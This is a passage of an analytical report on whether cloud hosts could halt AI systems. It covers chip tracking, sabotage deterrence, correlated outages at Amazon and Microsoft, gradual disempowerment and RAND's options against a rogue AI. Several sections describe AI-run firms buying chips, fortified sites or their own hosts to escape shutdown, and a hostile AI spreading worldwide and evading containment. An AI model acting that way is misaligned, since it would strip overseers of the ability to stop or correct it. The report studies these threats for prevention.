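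|---|---|---|
| Track deliveries of AI chips | High | Yes, since Nvidia and Google account for most chips and a few companies buy most of them |
| Move AI chips into registered data centres | Medium | Yes, since most are already in large data centres |
| Inspect data centres | High | Yes, since a few sites hold much of the compute |
| Monitor or restrict work at the data centre | High | Yes, since hosts already control the machines |
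| Shut down chip factories and prove it | High | Yes, since TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips |
| Protect models from theft | Medium | Partly, since there are fewer sites to guard but each is a bigger prize |
| Limit the release of open models | High | Hardly, since a developer can publish a model without its host's consent |
| Monitor or restrict personal computers | Low | No |
| Watch AI research | Medium | No, since researchers can work anywhere |

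Concentration makes AI data centres easier to inspect. Epoch AI tracks 86 of them and estimates that they contain 44% of the world's AI compute. Any large government could easily afford a permanent team of inspectors at each one. Inspecting the next 44% would probably take many more teams because it is likely to be spread over smaller sites.

Concentrated hosting therefore makes it easier to carry out measures aimed at large amounts of hardware, but it does little about published models, personal computers or new ideas. Yet Barnett and colleagues consider limits on access to models essential to most of the plans they examined. Once anyone can download a sufficiently dangerous model, controlling the data centres may no longer be enough. Developers have already published models that trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so published models might be the first reason the off switch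 fails.

One of their plans, a chip production moratorium, avoids most of the difficulty of checking what data centres do. States would stop making new AI chips altogether. Only a few dozen advanced factories matter, they are large and fragile, and a rival could watch them by satellite or through their electricity use. The authors suggest that one state could impose the moratorium alone as a last resort, though they don't say how its rivals would respond. It wouldn't turn off chips already installed, but it would prevent the recovery that could otherwise undo a halt by the hosts within seven months.

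### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rival states would not keep such an agreement voluntarily, because armies want the dangerous abilities that a moratorium would forbid, and each side would assume that the other was cheating if it had no way to check. The paper proposes that states threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the situation between the superpowers.

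A state would escalate in steps, starting by spying on a rival's developers. It could then secretly damage their training runs or make their chips fail more often, and after that openly attack the cooling or power systems with cyberweapons. It would launch missiles at data centres only if this failed, and the last step would be to attack many data centres or targets unconnected with AI. A developer could protect its data centre by burying it, but construction would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction.

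Concentration makes this strategy easier because spies and saboteurs have fewer places to watch, but it also means an attack could harm more people outside the dispute. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spare data centres that only serve consumers, and they recommend building large sites far from cities. But if a host runs a secret military project and a shipping clerk's AI assistant in the same building, an attack on the building's power supply stops both.

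The strategy also targets a different danger, a state that is close to gaining a decisive advantage from one large project. The Production Web contains no such project, only thousands of companies that sell goods at low prices. MIRI's *Summary* of its position makes a related objection, that countries might stop racing for strategic advantage but still build dangerous systems for economic reasons. To stop an AI-run economy by sabotage, a state would have to hit most of the large data centres at once, which is the last step in the escalation and could easily start a war.

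Deterrence works only under demanding conditions, even against a single project. Barnett and Scher point out that states need to see each other's progress and be able to interrupt it. Security at an AI company would have to be good enough to keep out terrorists but poor enough to let in a foreign intelligence service. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique of competition between states over advanced AI, adds that the doctrine works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it. A government that hadn't understood the threat might go ahead with its project and then mistake the sabotage for an unprovoked attack.

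The two strategies are fairly close. Hendrycks and colleagues say that joint off switches and inspections would make deterrence more stable, and they don't expect the standoff to last for decades. Barnett and Scher ask how a world of threatened sabotage might develop into one with an agreed off switch. The two groups disagree mainly about what would make China or the United States comply in the meantime. If each country could verify that the other's largest data centres were idle, neither would need to bomb them. Concentrated hosting makes this easier to verify.

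### How long the hosts will have this power

A host can stop an AI-run firm only while the firm rents its machines. OpenAI and Anthropic still rent theirs, but Google, Meta and SpaceX own data centres, and by Epoch AI's estimates their AI divisions used about 52% of the five leading developers' compute at the end of 2025. No outside host could shut down most of that compute if the developer refused to do so. A government could still order the company to shut it down, because people run the company and the law applies to them.

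The situation would be very different if AI systems managed companies that owned their data centres, as in the later part of Critch's version 1d. Suppose such companies start with no chips and buy a fraction *a* of all new ones. If total compute grows *g*-fold a year and no chips wear out, their share after *t* years is

a × (1 − g^(−t)).

If the DAOs buy half of all new chips and the world's AI compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, they own 31% of it after one year and 43% after two. If the five hyperscalers keep 71% of the rest, their share of the total falls to 49% and then 41%. Halting all five at the start would stop most of the world's AI compute, but after one year it would stop less than half. In version 1d, the DAOs begin work on fortified sites within six months, so this forecast may be too slow for that version.

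Better software could shorten the period further. Barnett and Scher warn that if dangerous AI needs fewer chips, governments will have to watch ever smaller data centres. Yudkowsky and Soares add in their supplement that running an AI system takes much less hardware than training it. In a few years, a company that now needs a hyperscaler might need only a warehouse, which it could buy through a human intermediary.

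Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of AI chips to begin soon because it will only get harder. They also describe a plan for a "last-minute wake-up", in which governments act only after serious harm has occurred. The plan begins with an emergency shutdown and would depend on AI systems being in known data centres at that moment. To help keep them there, chip makers could record who controls each large buyer, and governments could require AI-managed firms to rent from a host under human control. But governments would also have to watch for takeovers, because an AI-run firm rich enough to buy millions of chips could instead buy the company that hosts it.

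## Do AI systems that share a host fail together?

AI systems fail together when a part they all depend on breaks. An overheated building stops only the machines inside it, but a faulty change to a host's software can reach all the host's buildings within hours. Having few hosts makes large losses of AI compute more likely, though it does not in itself increase the average amount out of service.

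### Few hosts or many

Suppose *k* hosts own equal shares of the world's AI compute, and each is down for a fraction *p* of the time, independently of the others. Let Xᵢ be 1 when host *i* is down and 0 when it is running. The share of the world's compute that is missing is then

L = (X₁ + X₂ + … + Xₖ) / k.

Each Xᵢ averages *p*, so L also averages *p*, whatever the number of hosts. The variance, which measures how far L tends to stray from its average, does depend on the number. Each Xᵢ has a variance of p(1 − p). The variances of independent quantities add up, and dividing a quantity by *k* divides its variance by k², so

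Var(L) = k × p(1 − p) / k² = p(1 − p) / k.

If *p* is 0.001, each host is down for 8.8 hours a year. If a single host ran all the world's AI, all of it would be down for those 8.8 hours. If ten hosts each ran a tenth, a tenth of the world's AI would be down for about 87 hours a year, but two or more hosts would be down together for less than half an hour.

If the hosts differ in size, the sum of their squared shares replaces 1/k in the formula. The inverse of that sum is the effective number of owners, about eight, so the supply of AI compute should fluctuate about as much as if eight equal hosts owned it.

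Large losses matter more than small ones because the other hosts may be able to absorb a small one. If *k* hosts of equal size each normally use a fraction *u* of their capacity, the rest can take over a failed host's work as long as *u* is no more than 1 − 1/*k*. Ten hosts could therefore each run at up to 90% of capacity, but two could run at only 50%.

Concentration can also help, since a large host may be better run than a small one. If one large host were down for 3 hours a year and ten small ones for 9 hours each, using the large host would cut the average system's downtime by two-thirds. All the systems would still be far more likely to go down at the same time.

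Using more hosts can increase downtime for a customer who needs several of them at once. Say the shipping clerk's AI assistant runs on one host, the firm's email on another and the port's booking system on a third. The assistant can't finish its work if any of the three is down, which happens for about 26 hours a year, compared with 8.8 if all three systems shared one host. Spreading work over several hosts helps only if one can take over when another fails.

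### Faults that several hosts share

Real failures are not fully independent, because two hosts may use the same security software, buy the same chips or draw power from the same grid. When a single fault disables several supposedly independent systems, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Nuclear engineers have long used a simple calculation to judge how much such failures weaken their backup systems.

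Suppose a fraction *b* of each host's failures comes from causes that hit every host at once. All hosts are then down together with a probability of

bp + ((1 − b)p)ᵏ ≈ bp.

The second term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and it is tiny once there are more than two or three hosts. The table uses p = 0.001.

| Number of hosts | All down, if failures are independent | All down, if 5% of failures are common |
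|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.8 hours a year | 8.8 hours a year |
| 2 | 32 seconds a year | 27 minutes a year |
| 5 | 1 second in 32 million years | 26 minutes a year |
| 20 | Practically never | 26 minutes a year |

An average of 26 minutes a year could mean one outage of 14.5 hours every 33 years. Adding a third, fifth or twentieth host hardly reduces this downtime, because each new host is exposed to the same common causes. The variance also stops falling. If 5% of failures are common, even thousands of hosts are no steadier than 20 independent ones.

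### A naming fault at Amazon

Amazon's October 2025 outage began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on the 19th and lasted 14.5 hours. It centred on Northern Virginia, the company's most popular region. A region is a group of data centres in one part of the world, and hosts divide it into availability zones with separate buildings and power supplies.

The fault was in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates the name of a service into the numerical addresses of its machines. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* (2025) explains how the region lost the addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services need. One program regularly drew up lists of DynamoDB's current addresses, and a second program put them into effect. Amazon ran three copies of the second program, in three availability zones, so that the work would continue if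 one failed.

That night one copy was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its list was new, but before it finished, another copy put a newer list into effect. The slow copy overwrote the newer list with its old one. The other copy was deleting outdated lists, including the old one that was now in use. This left DynamoDB with no addresses, and the software could not repair the record on its own.

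Engineers found the fault within an hour and restored the addresses by 2:25 am, but the effects lasted another 12 hours. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost its connection to many of them and failed under the load of reconnecting. Amazon had no established procedure for this, and customers had trouble starting new machines until the afternoon.

AWS said that machines already running stayed healthy. An AI model loaded on Amazon's chips could therefore have kept answering requests that did not pass through a failed service. But a developer that needed extra machines for the morning's users could not count on getting them.

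The outage may also have weakened Amazon's ability to shut down customers' machines. The management system has to hold a valid lease on a server before it can change the state of the customers' machines there, and many of these leases expired during the night. If a government had ordered a halt at 3 am, Amazon's control plane might not have been able to carry it out, though staff could still have cut network connections or power.

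heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours. CyberCube, which models risks for insurers, put the insured losses at between $38 million and $581 million. The total cost to customers was probably higher, because such policies often pay only for losses after the first 8 to 12 hours.

### Three failures at Microsoft

On 29 October 2025, nine days after Amazon's recovery, Microsoft's cloud, Azure, had a worldwide outage. A faulty configuration change to Azure Front Door caused it, according to Microsoft's review as quoted by InfoQ (2025). Front Door is a content delivery network, which Uptime Institute's *What the Azure outage revealed about internet fragility* (2025) describes as a layer between users and applications. Front Door receives requests at many sites around the world and forwards them over Microsoft's private network. If it fails,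 users can lose access to applications even when the servers behind it are working.

The sites were spread across the world, but all took their settings from the same place. ThousandEyes' *Microsoft Azure Front Door Outage Analysis* (2025), based on the company's own measurements, found that the change had stopped machines across the global fleet from loading properly. Azure's status page marked every region as critical, and at least 20 Azure services had problems, including the portal customers use to manage their machines, according to The Stack. The outage lasted 8 hours and 20 minutes by the times in Microsoft's notice, which IsDown's *Information* (2025) reproduces. The same service had already failed for 8.5 hours on 9 October.

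A smaller incident began on 30 September 2026. CNews' *Microsoft взломала собственные облака, обрушив VPN, VMware и другие сервисы* (2026) reports that maintenance on the operating system beneath Azure's network gateways interrupted or slowed connections between customers' own networks and Azure in at least 18 regions, from Mexico to South Korea. Some gateways lost only their backup and kept working. Microsoft paused the maintenance and had dealt with the last effects by 2:15 am UTC on 1 October, less than six hours after the work began. Using a second region on another continent would not have protected a customer if both regions were affected.

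The longest of the three failures affected Microsoft 365, an office software suite, on 12 and 13 November 2026. The gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, had contained a defect since July. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together exposed it: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the same gateways, and North American usage was at its daily peak.

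About 14% of the servers were out of service, so each of the others had about 16% more work even before the Teams traffic arrived. When overloaded servers stopped responding, software sent their users to healthy ones, which then became overloaded too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, according to a Microsoft executive quoted in Business Standard's *Over 80% of servers were down at peak of global outage*. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that, in the final report, this figure covers only North America.

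Moving users away from a failed server usually keeps a service running, but in this case it turned separate failures into a shared one. The calculation with a fixed *b* does not account for this effect, because the chance that the next server fails rises with each server lost.

The effects of a Microsoft 365 outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, based on the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Barriers between regions should have contained the damage, but a separate fault made them fail. Recovery was slow because waiting users overwhelmed each server as it came back. A host that restarted its AI machines after a halt could face a similar rush of users.

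Some of the consequences went well beyond office work. British police forces could not receive crime reports online. Okunytė (2026) reports in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital* that chlorine injured 15 guests at a German theme park hotel after the outage blocked warnings. The rating agency Morningstar DBRS estimated insured losses at $300 million to $500 million, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026).

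During the outage, OpenAI and Anthropic had problems with the connectors that let ChatGPT and Claude read a user's Microsoft email and calendar, according to *Microsoft's Outlook and Teams outage passes 12 hours* (Stanciuc, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that Anthropic said its connector's mail, calendar and search tools returned errors for many requests. Neither company attributed an outage of the models themselves to Microsoft's failure. The shipping clerk could still have asked Claude to draft a message to the port, but Claude might not have found the email with the container's number.

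### Heat, lightning and drones

Physical faults tend to last longer than software faults but affect a smaller area. The table compares the four software failures with four physical ones that Financial Express describes. Its descriptions come mostly from a list kept by Control Plane, a company that tracks cloud outages.

| Outage | Cause | Duration | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2025 | Conflict between two copies of a naming program | 14.5 hours | One region, plus some sign-ins elsewhere |
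| Azure, 29 October 2025 | Faulty configuration change | 8 hours 20 minutes | All regions |
| Azure, 30 September 2026 | Maintenance of network gateways | Under 6 hours | At least 18 regions |
| Microsoft 365, November 2026 | Dormant defect exposed by heavy load | 23 hours 50 minutes | Worldwide |
| Amazon, Virginia, May 2026 | Overheating and power loss | 21.5 hours | One availability zone |
| Azure, West US 2, May 2026 | Cooling failure after lightning | 22 hours | Two availability zones |
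| Google, London, October 2026 | Power cut and failed backup generators | 6 hours | One availability zone |
| Amazon, UAE and Bahrain, March 2026 | Damage attributed to drone strikes | Over 8 months, and unresolved on 10 November | Two regions |

In London, batteries took over from the grid as planned, but a faulty controller kept the emergency generators from supplying power once the batteries ran down. The overheated servers in Virginia shut themselves down to avoid damage. In both cases, a customer with a working copy of its system in another region could have kept operating.

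The damage in the Gulf was much worse. Control Plane lists Amazon's region in the United Arab Emirates as affected from 1 March 2026 and the one in Bahrain from 2 March, and attributes the damage to drone strikes. According to its list, Amazon declared that neither region could reliably support customers' applications, and some data stored only in those regions could not be recovered. A regional war damaged both sites even though they are in different countries, several hundred kilometres apart, which would be ample protection against a fire or a flood. A customer in Dubai who kept a backup in Bahrain would have lost both the original data and the backup.

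Data centres can therefore be damaged in a war over something other than AI, as well as targeted in the conflict over AI that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

None of these failures stopped every machine that a host owned, so a *p* of 0.001 may be too high for a complete loss. There is little evidence about *b*. Control Plane counted 18 major outages at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the network company Cloudflare between January and 10 November 2026, and Financial Express describes nine of them. None of the nine hit more than one company. If 5% of failures were common to all, there would be a 63% chance that none of the nine was. If the share were 25%, the chance would still be 8%. The nine outages therefore fit the assumed 5% but do not rule out a share several times higher.

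### One data centre, several AI companies

On 3 September 2026, an outage at SpaceX's computing centre in Memphis took down Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, for about three and a half hours. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them. The failure at one site therefore disrupted computing for at least one other company.

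ChatGPT and Claude also had problems that morning. Anthropic rents machines in Memphis, but Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that it attributed its errors only to an infrastructure issue, while OpenAI attributed its own to a routing error. Nobody has confirmed that the three outages shared a cause, so they are not evidence of a common-cause failure across all three developers.

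The programming tool Cursor blamed its own problems on problems with Grok and Claude, two of the models it offers, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. Being able to choose among models should help when one is down, but a program or user that depends on a particular model still has to switch.

Users who switch services during an outage can also spread the failure between companies that share no equipment. Suppose Claude needed 500,000 H100-equivalents to serve its users, compared with OpenAI's 870,000, and a third of Claude's work moved to ChatGPT during an outage. The load on OpenAI's machines would rise by about a fifth within an hour. If those machines were already near capacity, ChatGPT would slow down or fail too, much as the healthy servers did at Microsoft.

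### Separate regions and several clouds

A customer can guard well against local failures, such as overheating, lightning or a cut cable, by running copies in two regions. During Amazon's outage, customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though updates to and from Virginia lagged. A second region would not have helped a customer behind Azure Front Door on 29 October, because that failure reached all regions.

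Copies on two hosts would have helped in both cases. With the earlier figures, a second host reduces a customer's downtime from 8.8 hours a year to 27 minutes. To keep running at full capacity after losing one of *k* equal hosts, the customer must keep idle machines on the others equal to 1/(k − 1) of their normal work: 100% with two hosts, 50% with three and 25% with five.

Large AI developers have research compute that they could use to serve users if a host failed, and most cloud customers don't. OpenAI needs only about half its compute to serve users. If its three main hosts each supplied a third of its total compute and one failed, two-thirds would remain. OpenAI could pause research and reassign those chips to ChatGPT, provided that copies of the model were ready and the remaining hosts' networks could carry the traffic. A small company that sells a single AI product may have no research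 compute to reassign.

A company that uses several clouds can't necessarily switch between them. Nearly all respondents to Google Cloud's survey got compute from several sources, but a company that keeps its database at Amazon, its email at Microsoft and its AI at Google has no backup supplier for any of them. Work that depends on all three stops when any one of them fails.

Plans for switching can also depend on the host that has failed. Akamai, which competes with Amazon in some services, said some customers' written instructions assumed access to Amazon interfaces that were down. After the Azure outage, Microsoft blocked customers from changing their Front Door settings for days as a precaution. A Microsoft moderator, replying to a customer on the company's support forum (Podlawski, 2025), gave 5 November as the end date for the restrictions.

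### What defeats the separation

Cloud regions that look independent may rely on the same service to check who has access. For about an hour and a half during Amazon's outage, users of its Redshift data warehouse in every region could not run queries with one common type of credential, because the software in each region relied on a service in Virginia to look up their permissions. A similar dependency could leave an AI model in Ireland running normally but with no way to verify that a user is a customer.

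Naming services create a similar dependence, because a program has to find a machine before using it. After the October outage, Amazon switched off the faulty naming software worldwide until it could fix the problem, because the same fault could have occurred elsewhere.

Hosts try to limit the damage from software updates by installing them in stages and watching for trouble, which works if an update fails right away. Microsoft's gateway update went out over several weeks and then ran worldwide for more than three months without any problem, so the defect was already everywhere when the conditions that triggered it arose. iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains that Microsoft had run its load tests on older hardware, and the defect was worse on newer machines with more processor cores.

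A faulty update can also crash computers at more than one host. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed an update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Some were in Amazon's and Google's clouds, and others were in airports, hospitals and banks. Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in cloud outages, estimated that the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. A company with copies of its system at two hosts could have lost both if it protected them with CrowdStrike's program.

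Hosts that use the same chips could also fail together. Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave all run Nvidia chips. A defect in the software that operates these chips could affect all three hosts, so a developer might not escape it by moving from one to another. No fault of this kind is publicly known to have stopped several hosts at once. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips use different software, so one defect is less likely to affect all the world's AI compute.

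Using several kinds of chips also has drawbacks. Anthropic runs Claude on Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium, and its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The bugs were harder to diagnose because their symptoms varied between types of hardware. Claude was still available, so a user with a copy on a second host would not have known when to switch. A fault like this may do more harm than a one-day outage if it causes an AI agent to book the wrong container for three weeks.

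Microsoft has promised to reduce some of these shared dependencies. It plans to split its gateway capacity into separate parts, shrink its failure zones and change where Teams traffic goes when a gateway fails, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). These changes should make it less likely that one fault stops all of Microsoft's email, but they can't protect a customer from a fault in software that Microsoft shares with other hosts.

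### How regulators have responded

Financial regulators have gone furthest, because a cloud outage could stop many banks from making payments on the same day. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied since January 2025. That November, the EU's supervisors for banking, insurance and securities designated 19 technology suppliers as critical, including the European subsidiaries of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Supervisors can inspect these companies and recommend changes. If a company withholds information or obstructs an inspection, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover per day for up to six months.

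The United Kingdom has a similar law. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party if the supplier's failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury used this power in July 2026. A designated company must test how it would cope with severe disruption and report serious incidents to the Bank of England and the other financial regulators.

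These rules cover the services that banks and insurers buy. A shipping firm may also benefit when Amazon makes a region more reliable for banks, because they may use the same data centers. But the regulators are not required to assess what would happen to ports if an AI service failed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was on the EU's list of 19.

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority treated cloud concentration as a problem of price and choice. In July 2025 it found that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure, and that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. Fees for moving data out of a cloud and technical differences between clouds discouraged switching. Microsoft also made it more expensive to run some of its software on competitors' clouds. The authority's inquiry group recommended investigating whether both companies should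 come under special competition rules.

If switching became cheaper, more customers could afford a working copy on a second host, and smaller hosts might grow. This would raise *k* in the earlier calculation but have little effect on *b*, because competing hosts can still buy the same chips and use the same security software. The EU's supervisors may be better placed to find such shared parts, because the 19 companies they oversee include the data-centre landlords Equinix and Digital Realty, which can house several competing clouds in one building.

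## Could a society that relies on AI afford to stop it?

A society that relies on AI could probably withstand a one-day halt, but a month-long halt might do far more than thirty times as much damage. In version 1c of Critch's story, people resist a shutdown because automated companies supply their food and housing. A host could switch off the model that runs a fortified factory, but the factory would then stop producing goods. The harm from a halt depends on how much of the work people could still do themselves.

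### How dependence grows

Suppose the shipping firm employs ten clerks when it buys its AI assistant. It dismisses nobody but stops replacing those who leave. If 15% leave each year, four or five clerks remain after five years and two after ten. Their knowledge also goes out of date, because the port changes its forms and the newer clerks have only approved the assistant's suggestions. The firm could cover a halt in the first year with some overtime, but in a halt in the tenth year it could no longer rebook most of its containers.

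The port and the customs office may also replace their telephone desks with AI agents. A clerk who remembers how to rebook a container by phone would then have nobody to call. If a shipment depends on ten such services, and each has a 90% chance of having a working manual substitute, the chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

Some services may also need each other to restart. The port's agent might wait for customs clearance while the customs agent waits for the port's cargo list. After a one-day shutdown, both could use stored data, but after a month-long one, people would have to enter much of the data by hand. Electricity grids have a similar problem after a total blackout. Most power stations need electricity to start, so grid operators keep a few that can start without it.

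### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of dependence could make people lose their influence over society as a whole. They think economies and governments serve people tolerably well largely because both need people. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. Governments rely on citizens to pay taxes and staff the army, which gives governments a reason to educate people and listen to them.

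If AI does most of the work, that reason weakens. States funded by oil already show this, since they depend less on taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. People could still vote, boycott companies or strike, but a strike has little force if the employer doesn't need the workers.

This can happen without any AI system seizing power. As in Critch's Production Web, companies hand decisions to AI to keep up with competitors, and states do the same to keep up with other states. Skills can disappear before AI can replace them, because firms and workers stop investing in training once they expect automation. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

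Attempts to protect people in one area can make them weaker in another. If a government taxes AI companies and distributes the money, citizens can still buy food, but they depend on a state that no longer needs them. They could remain well off but decide very little. Worse, AI-run businesses could outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider the process effectively irreversible and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

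A host could still turn the machines off in such a world. But the government that ordered the shutdown would lose most of its tax revenue, and its citizens would lose the payments that revenue funds.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include only the feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, the theories of how social systems interact that Kulveit and colleagues draw on neglect conflict. People who lose their jobs or autonomy organise, as the Luddites did when they broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers did when they demanded rules on AI in 2023. He also expects institutions to produce different results in Europe, China and the United States, which makes a uniform, worldwide loss of control less likely.

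*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply, doubts that handing decisions to AI is bad in itself. It argues that because people are selfish and often incompetent, a well-aligned AI might give them more control over their situation. It also suggests that people could respond to problems as they emerge.

These replies are stronger for the early years than for later ones. A union that keeps writers or clerks in their jobs also preserves skills that a halt would require. But the Luddites didn't stop the machines, and Jedlička concedes that such revolts often had little lasting effect. He also expects people who earn their living from AI, such as the staff of AI companies and the firms that serve them, to form a rich and powerful bloc that defends it. People can respond to problems as they emerge only while a response is still feasible, and anticipatory disinvestment makes responding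 harder before the problem is obvious.

### Why short outages are a poor guide

After an outage of a few hours, a factory still has parts in its warehouse and a shop still has goods on its shelves. Staff postpone what they can and catch up the next day. Most people expect the service to return, so they wait. If they didn't know how long a halt would last, they might rush to withdraw money or stock up on food. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers believe it will. Similarly, if people believed supermarkets would run out of food, they could empty the shelves within a day, even if deliveries continued.

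Published estimates deal mostly with short disruptions. In 2018 the insurance market Lloyd's and the modelling firm AIR Worldwide estimated that businesses would lose a total of about $7 billion to $15 billion in income if one of the top three American cloud companies went down for three to six days. They used data on which businesses relied on which cloud company.

In a 2016 study for Facebook, Deloitte instead based its estimate on how much the internet contributes to a country's economy. It estimated that a highly connected country would lose about 1.9% of a day's GDP for each day without the internet. At that rate, the United States, with a GDP of about $30 trillion a year, would lose $1.6 billion a day, or $47 billion in a month.

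The monthly figure is implausibly low. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed only a small fraction of the world's computers. It still cost the world about $13 billion, according to estimates cited in Jackson's *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (2026), a paper on resilience from the research organisation RAND. A month without any internet would surely cost the United States alone more than four times as much. The monthly figure comes from multiplying a daily cost by thirty, which wrongly assumes that the thirtieth day would be no worse than the first.

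A simple model allows for this. Suppose each firm can work without AI until it runs out of stock, cash or staff who can cope, and then stops. If this takes *m* days on average and firms run out at a constant rate, the share that has stopped by day *t* is 1 − e^(−t/m). The total loss over a halt of *T* days, measured in days of normal output, is then

T − m(1 − e^(−T/m)).

If *m* is ten days, a one-day halt reduces output by about 0.05 days' worth and a thirty-day halt by 20.5 days' worth, roughly 420 times as much. Multiplying the one-day loss by thirty would underestimate the thirty-day loss by 93%.

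The ten days are invented, and the model leaves out two effects. A firm that stops may force its customers to stop too, which would increase the loss. But after a few weeks, retired clerks might return and firms might find simpler ways of working, which would start to reduce the daily loss. A society that had kept more of its old skills would reach that point sooner.

### A hospital group without AI

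Consider an imaginary hospital group that uses AI for scheduling, pharmacy and billing:

- The scheduling system fills 4,000 outpatient appointments a day. The remaining clerks can fill 1,000, and the calendar is full for the next two weeks.
- The pharmacy system checks 6,000 prescriptions a day for dangerous combinations and orders new stock. The pharmacists can check 2,000 by hand, and the shelves hold enough drugs for ten days.
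- The billing system brings in $10 million a day, which is also what the group spends. Staff can bill a fifth of that by hand, and the group has $200 million in the bank.

| System | After one day | After thirty days |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Clinics work from a printed list, and 3,000 booking requests wait | 34,000 appointments have gone unfilled |
| Pharmacy | Pharmacists have checked the 2,000 riskiest prescriptions | 120,000 prescriptions have gone unchecked, and drugs may have been short since day 11 |
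| Billing | $8 million will arrive late | The cash ran out on day 25 |

If someone has printed the list, the one-day halt is only a nuisance. After the thirty-day halt, doctors who could see 200 extra patients a day would need almost six months to clear the backlog. The unchecked prescriptions are more serious than the backlog because some could kill a patient.

If this group alone lost its AI, its wholesaler could still deliver drugs and insurers could still pay earlier bills. A general halt might also stop the wholesaler's ordering system and the insurers' claims systems, leaving the group short of drugs and money.

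Hospitals have survived long computer failures. In May 2021 Ireland's public health service switched off all its computers to contain a ransomware attack that had encrypted its data. Staff returned to paper and cancelled many appointments. The attackers handed over the decryption key within a week, but the service still needed about four months to restore everything. Machines that a host had stopped cleanly would be easier to restart. But the Irish staff could fall back on paper because many had used it before.

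The 2024 failure of Change Healthcare was closer to the billing example. Criminals disabled the company, which handled claims for much of the American health system, and for weeks many hospitals and clinics struggled to get paid. Its owner, UnitedHealth, advanced them billions of dollars. In a general halt, any such lender might have lost its own systems too.

### RAND's three extreme options

The harm to the hospital group is collateral damage, meaning harm to people and services that a measure did not target. Some proposed ways to stop a dangerous AI would cause far more. In another RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) examines three options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He assumes that a hostile AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and threatens a catastrophe.

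The first option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground to create an electromagnetic pulse, which induces a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. At its maximum strength of 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse induces 500 volts in a one-centimetre wire, which can destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, and many data centres may offer similar protection.

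The field from a single explosion reaches at least three-quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States alone would take 50 to 100 explosions, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. The pulses could wreck power grids that people need to survive, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war. He considers the option extremely unlikely to meet the conditions for success.

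The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. One method would be to attack the Domain Name System, whose 13 root servers hold the top level of the internet's address book. Twelve organisations operate them, nine of them based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would continue to work for about a day, and an AI could store the numerical addresses and do without names.

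A second method is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes. Governments could also disconnect the buildings where networks meet. Disconnecting the busiest 10 or 20, along with important undersea cables, might disrupt most traffic, but there are over a thousand such buildings, more than 600 active or planned cables, and many private links.

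All three methods would at best contain the AI, and people would have to remove it without using the internet. The methods would also interrupt payments, emergency services and the control of power and water systems.

The last option is to use specialised AI against the hostile one. Some programs, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power that the hostile AI needs. Others would find and delete it. Vermeer thinks these programs are more likely to work than the other options, but they are speculative. A program with enough freedom to defeat a hostile AI might also escape human control.

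Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable, so governments should concentrate on prevention and on agreeing plans with other countries in advance. He leaves out cutting power to data centres because its effects are local, though he says it would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if the targets were known.

### The collateral damage of a halt by hosts

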